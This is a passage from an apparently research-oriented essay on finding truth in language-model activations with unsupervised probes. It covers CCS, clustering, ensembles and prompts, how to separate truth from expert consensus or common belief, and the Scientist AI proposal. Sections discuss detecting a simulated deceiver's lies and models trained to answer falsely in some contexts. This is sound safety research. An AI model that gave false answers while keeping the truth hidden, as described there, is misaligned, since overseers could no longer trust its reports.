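Across all the questions, both searches become more accurate as the model grows, so rising accuracy is poor evidence that a search has found truth until accuracy passes 95 percent. On the 50 questions, a search that reports the consensus gets worse as the model improves. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in 2021, with popular misconceptions in place of expert consensus.

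The example assumes that errors in reporting the truth are random. But a model learns mostly from what experts write, so its estimate of the truth would probably be wrong most often on the same 50 questions. A score of 95 percent on them is therefore optimistic.

### Questions on which the experts were wrong

Researchers could test models on questions where expert opinion clearly favored one answer until a proof established the other. The models' training data would have to end before the proof. Mathematics suits this test because a proof settles the matter, whereas a new consensus in medicine or history might itself be wrong.

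A candidate appeared in October 2026, when OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that multiplies two n-digit integers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, as Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026). Most experts had believed that n log n was the best possible rate of growth, according to a note on the algorithm by the mathematician David Harvey (October 2026). A model trained before October 2026 could therefore judge the claim "No method of multiplying integers can improve on n log n as the numbers get longer", which is false although most experts believed it at the time.

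The test could work as follows:

1. Collect many such questions, along with others on which a later proof confirmed what most experts believed. Without the second group, a search that always contradicted the experts would get a perfect score.
2. Ask each model what most experts believe, to check that it has learned the consensus.
3. Run the unsupervised search on ordinary questions, and decide which of its two labels means "true" before looking at the test questions.
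4. Apply the result to the test questions, and repeat this with several sizes of model from one family.

If the score on the overturned questions fell towards zero as models grew, while the score on the confirmed ones rose, the search's answers would be matching expert consensus more closely. If both scores rose well above 50 percent, the search would be finding something more accurate than expert opinion. One question isn't enough to show either pattern, because guessing would get it right half the time. Ten overturned questions would be more informative, because guessing would get at least nine right only about 1 percent of the time.

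A low score would be harder to interpret than a high one. Experts had reasons for their view before the proof, and a model that weighed the same evidence might have reached that view on its own. Even a perfect report of the model's best estimate would then be wrong. Researchers could reduce this ambiguity by choosing questions that the same model can solve given enough time to reason. The multiplication result looks promising because an AI system found the algorithm. But a model that can find a proof after long reasoning may not represent the answer when it merely reads the question. A search of its activations at that point could therefore fail even if truth would be more salient than consensus whenever the model represented both.

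## Telling truth apart from other coherent sets of answers

If some other stance is more salient than truth, a search that returns only its top result fails, but one that returns every coherent stance could still succeed if somebody could tell which one was true. Collin Burns sketched such a plan in 2022, shortly after the first CCS results.

### Listing the candidates

Burns's plan begins by finding every truth-like feature that a model consistently uses. CCS finds one low-loss probe, and a modified version then looks for another whose answers are uncorrelated with the first probe's, and so on until it finds no more. The next step is to choose from this list, a choice Burns measured in bits. He usually imagined one to three bits, or two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different. He thought that getting to such a list might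 be almost the full problem.

The search would have to relax the requirement that answers be uncorrelated. If truth and common belief agree on 90 percent of a balanced set of questions, their correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a search that had found one would skip the other. Requiring only orthogonal directions is too weak, because a model can spread one feature over many activations. Roger's 20 orthogonal probes all gave mostly the same answers. The search would need probes that disagree on a small share of questions, but two noisy probes for the same feature also disagree on a small share.

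Farquhar and colleagues replied that the list would be long, because so many people's beliefs help predict text. They also doubted that stricter consistency checks would shorten it, because a simulated person's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. Five of the six authors thought there was about a 70 percent chance that consistency-based methods in general won't be directly helpful.

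Paul Christiano was less worried, provided that a model represents truth very simply. Answers calculated to look like the truth would then be much more complicated than truth itself, and he thought stricter consistency checks could easily rule out any rival simpler than those calculated answers. This is a good reply to the worry about calculated imitations but a weaker one to the worry about human belief. A model needs to represent what humans believe to predict text, so it may already represent this as simply as it represents truth.

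### How much ten questions can settle

Suppose there are 1,024 candidates and we know without error how each one answers every question. If a question splits them evenly, learning the correct answer eliminates 512. A second such question leaves 256, and after ten only one remains. A million candidates would take only 20 questions, so a long list is not a serious obstacle in itself.

Real rivals would take longer to eliminate, because most of them are usually right. If each of the 1,023 false candidates has an independent 90 percent chance of being right on any question, it takes 66 questions to bring the expected number of survivors below one. The probe for truth makes mistakes too. If it is right 90 percent of the time, it has only a 35 percent chance of answering ten questions without an error, so a user would have to compare total scores instead of eliminating candidates at their first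 mistake. That comparison is still feasible with a few hundred reliable answers.

The method fails if even one candidate stance differs from truth only on questions people cannot check. That stance and truth predict the same answer to every checkable question, so each new answer leaves the odds between them unchanged. Ten well-chosen questions may cut the list from 1,024 candidates to these two, but ten thousand more checkable questions would not separate them.

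In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts with labeled examples that fit "label what is true" and "label what sounds true" equally well. The examples were obviously true or false claims, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The models then had to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there.

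The researchers repeated the test on checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points during pretraining. The OLMo 3 models switched back and forth between the two rules, even though their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Wen, Wu and colleagues suggest that general and shallow ways of processing text compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which one prevails. Larger models switched less overall, but they still switched on harder tasks. People know the right answers in this experiment, so they could choose a good checkpoint. If nobody could check the answers, the rule a model followed would depend on when the developers happened to stop training.

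### Tests that need no correct answers

In a 2024 talk about the work of Farquhar and colleagues, Vikrant Varma suggested looking for structural differences between truth and other features. Burns had proposed two tests of this kind.

The first approach relies on the limits of human knowledge. On a question that only a superhuman model can answer, a feature for what a person would say should score near 0.5, while the feature for the model's own belief should score near 0 or 1. A user would need a set of such questions but not their answers. If one candidate feature scored 200 unsolved problems between 0.45 and 0.55 and another scored nearly all of them below 0.05 or above 0.95, the second would be the model's own belief.

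CCS is poorly suited to this test because its loss penalizes a probe for giving both answers a score of 0.5. Training on the hard questions could therefore make a human-belief probe look confident, so a user should train on ordinary questions and keep the hard ones for the test. Other methods can also be overconfident. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political claims that have no correct answer, no label-free method was clearly less confident about the politics. A probe trained with labels, including a target of 0.5 for every political claim, did much better, but it may simply have learned to recognize politics.

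The test also fails where people are confidently wrong. Before October 2026, for example, a feature for expert belief would have assigned a high probability to the claim that no method of multiplying integers could improve on n log n steps. If the model's own estimate was also high, the test could not distinguish the two. If the model's estimate was properly uncertain because the claim was unproved, the test would select the feature for expert belief.

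A model may also simulate a speaker who is supposed to know more than any person, such as an all-knowing computer in a novel. A prophet or a crank with a theory of everything would be just as sure about questions that nobody can answer. The test can rule out simulated speakers who admit ignorance, but it gives no reason to trust the confident ones that remain.

Burns's second test concerns a model that represents what a dishonest AI system would say. Suppose only two candidates remain, the model's own view (A) and the deceiver's answers (B), and the user doesn't know which is which. A and B disagree exactly where the deceiver lies. Burns hypothesizes that a simulated deceiver has to keep track of when it is lying, so the disagreements should be easier to predict from the representations behind B than from those behind A.

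The reasoning depends on an asymmetry between A and B. Let ℓ be 1 when the deceiver lies and 0 otherwise. The model needs both A and ℓ to produce B, because B is A reversed whenever ℓ is 1, but it needs neither B nor ℓ to produce A. If the same activations contain both stances, however, it may be impossible to tell which representations belong to which stance, and a probe might read the disagreement from either. Burns also assumed that the simulated deceiver would not be aware of the test and adapt to it.

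Some evidence supports the assumption that a model retains the truth while giving false answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give false answers in some contexts. Probes on the middle layers, including ones trained without labels, transferred well from contexts with truthful answers to contexts with false ones. Standard methods for detecting unusual activations could also flag when a model was not tracking the truth, without labeled examples. These results are consistent with the success of the probe with forced opposites during role-play. The experiments did not test whether the traces of a lie would reveal which of two unlabeled candidates was lying.

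The test is also designed to detect lies, but most people who repeat a misconception believe it. A model could represent their belief without any signal for lying. It might even compute its own estimate by starting from common belief and reversing it wherever it recognizes a myth. The signal that predicts disagreement would then be part of how the model computes its own estimate, and the test would mislabel that estimate as the lie. This is plausible if, as Burns guessed, models represent human opinion first and develop their own estimate later.

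### Prompts that ask for the truth

A user can try to make truth more salient before the search, instead of choosing from a list. Farquhar and colleagues compared three prompts on TruthfulQA: a plain question, literal instructions that warn against common myths, and the same instructions addressed to a Professor Smith. They took the wording of the Professor Smith prompt unchanged from Lin and colleagues, who had found that it improved models' written answers. Laurito and colleagues later used the same three kinds of prompt.

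On Chinchilla, the label-free methods did poorly with the plain prompt and better with the other two. K-means and the principal-component method improved most. True and false answers formed no visible groups along the three directions of greatest variance with the plain prompt, but began to separate with the other two.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge should not depend on whether the prompt asks for literal answers, and that there is no principled way to choose a prompt. The first point is somewhat too strong for TruthfulQA. A question about what happens when someone smashes a mirror has both a literal and a folkloric answer, and the instruction makes clear which one the user wants. The second point is harder to answer, because the best prompt was the one with the highest accuracy, and measuring accuracy requires knowing the correct answers.

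The instruction also helps because its writer knew that the competing answers were myths. Nobody can write such a specific warning about an error no one has noticed. Professor Smith is a character too, and a model imitating a careful professor may repeat what careful professors get wrong. Even an explicit request can fail. On LIAR, most methods followed political leaning although the prompt asked about factual correctness.

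### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tested ensembles that come close to Burns's plan. They start with 128 or 256 candidate probes (seven or eight bits), which are either random directions or the leading principal components, and combine the candidates' scores instead of choosing one. The hope is that at least one candidate tracks truth even if the most salient one does not.

Canavan and colleagues weighted the candidates in two ways. The consensus method adds probes one at a time. It keeps a probe's labels if they agree with the ensemble so far on more than half the examples, and otherwise reverses them. The other method uses labeled comparisons between numbers. If r is the probability that a candidate ranks a random true comparison above a random false one, its weight is proportional to

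exp[(r − 0.5) / 0.1]

A candidate with r = 0.9 therefore gets about 20 times the weight of one with r = 0.6.

The ensembles of principal components succeeded on LIAR but failed on Civil Comments. Weighting by consensus favors whatever most of the candidates share, which may be a rival to truth. Weighting by number comparisons favors every stance that gets simple arithmetic right, including those of both political parties. Canavan and colleagues also rescaled the probes so that their scores all had the same variance, which should have kept the most salient directions from dominating, but this made the results worse on the mathematics problems with a professor's remark.

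They also trained a single probe on hard and easy questions together, with the loss

L = L_CCS(hard, unlabeled) + λ · L_labels(easy)

where λ sets the weight of the labeled questions. The first term was meant to find salient concepts in the hard data and the second to exclude irrelevant ones. The combined probe still followed political leaning on LIAR when the prompt asked for fact. A rival that answers every easy question correctly adds nothing to the second term, so no value of λ can exclude it.

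Easy labels alone did help in one experiment, which involved detecting malicious computer commands when at least 99 percent of the training sequences were safe. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained only on number comparisons ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87 percent of the time. No other method exceeded 75 percent. The probe had an advantage because it never used the unbalanced training set. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the same method reached only 67 percent.

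Christiano advised Burns that adding any available labels should only make a method more likely to work, but warned that a method that needs the labels to perform well is probably overfitting. If a method found a stance that agrees with truth on all the easy questions, instead of truth itself, it would also perform well on held-out easy questions, so testing on them would not reveal the mistake.

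### Removing distractions by clustering

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalization, changes the step in which CCS subtracts average activations:

1. Average the activations of the two texts in each contrast pair. This mostly cancels whatever reverses with the answer and keeps what the texts share, such as the word "Banana".
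2. Sort these averages into clusters with an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Within each cluster, normalize the activations for the two answers separately.
4. Train CCS or another label-free probe on the result.

In the earlier example, changing the answer shifted the activations by u before "Banana" and by v before "Shed". Subtracting one average from all the pairs left (u − v)/2 or its opposite, so the probe could detect which word followed. If the clusters match the two words, the method subtracts u in one cluster and v in the other, and this difference disappears. The difference between true and false answers remains as long as each cluster contains both favorable and unfavorable reviews.

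The table gives average accuracy (%) on Mistral-7B with the original normalization and with clusters.

| Test | CCS | CCS with clusters | First component | First component with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 |
| Alice's opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 |
| Misconceptions, plain prompt | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 |
| Misconceptions, literal prompt | 73 | 74 | 79 | 79 |
| Misconceptions, Professor Smith | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 |

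Clustering recovered much of the accuracy lost to random words. When the prompts included Alice's opinion, it helped CCS but not the principal-component method. It made almost no difference on the questions about misconceptions, which contained no inserted distraction. Laurito and colleagues say that their method cannot separate a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

The method's design suggests why. It assumes that the cluster averages contain little information about truth, which Laurito and colleagues say seems to hold in practice but needs more study. If the clusters instead separated favorable reviews from unfavorable ones, the normalization would remove the feature the probe was meant to find. Truth and common belief are both verdicts on the same claim, and both reverse when the answer does, so nothing in the procedure ensures that it would remove common belief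 and leave truth.

Canavan and colleagues applied cluster normalization to the mathematics problems with a professor's remark and found no appreciable gain for CCS or the principal-component method. This may be because the problems clustered by topic or wording rather than by which solution the professor supported. To identify that solution, the model has to compare a number in the remark with the two solutions, so the professor's choice is less conspicuous than a stray word at the end of the text.

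### Recording who made each claim

All these remedies are for models trained on text in which claims and facts look the same. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking the difference in the training data. The proposed design, Scientist AI, would estimate the probability that a statement is true instead of predicting the next word.

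The training data would present direct measurements, the results of running programs and proven statements as facts. It would present nearly everything else as communication acts, which record who said something, where and when. For example, the data would record only that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. Whether the claim is true would be a latent variable, which the system never observes and has to infer. Whenever the system explained why somebody asserted X, it would have to consider "X is true" as part of the explanation.

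A user could then ask about X itself or about who would assert X, and the wording of the question would show which one the user meant. If this worked, nobody would have to pick out the truth from a list of unnamed candidates.

Recording sources can also help a system judge how strongly repetition supports a claim. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and each of four sources is four times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. If the sources are independent, the odds become 4⁴ = 256 to 1, a probability of about 99.6 percent. If the other three copied the first, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80 percent. Dates and authors can help reveal such copying. They help less when the same faulty intuition misleads everyone separately, because the system then needs a measurement or a proof to discover the mistake.

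The proposal depends on "X is true" coming to mean that X is true. A variable that meant "well-informed people accept X" might explain what people write just as well. Bengio and colleagues answer that facts generally cause beliefs, and that a single fact can explain many statements by different people in different contexts. They expect a variable with the wrong meaning to fit badly with measurements, contradictions and translations. Old records could help distinguish the two meanings, because they include claims that experts accepted until a measurement refuted them. But where no measurement or proof has contradicted the experts, both meanings fit the data. The system would have to extend the right meaning from cases people have checked to cases they cannot check, as in easy-to-hard generalization. Bengio and colleagues treat its success as an assumption that needs testing.

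Sorting the records also requires judgment. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a summary from the nonprofit that Bengio founded, gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement. The statement is true, but it was inferred from many studies rather than measured directly, so somebody has to decide which conclusions count as facts. If a mistaken conclusion were accepted, the system would learn it as an observed fact. Bengio and colleagues try to limit this risk by treating scientific theories, like most other sources, as communication acts.

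They specify what the sorting should achieve but give no finished algorithm for it, and they do not test a trained system in the paper. Their design also cannot start from an existing pretrained language model, though they suggest fine-tuning one on sorted data as an experiment. They acknowledge that the design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the system might hold beliefs that it cannot put into words.

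They propose testing whether a system treats "X" and "somebody asserted X" differently, and whether its answers stay the same when the wording or language changes. This test would be more demanding if it used claims that experts accepted until a proof overturned them. A system trained before the proof should give "experts accept X" a high probability. If it gave "X is true" a low probability, it would be distinguishing the two statements on a question that people could not yet have labelled correctly.
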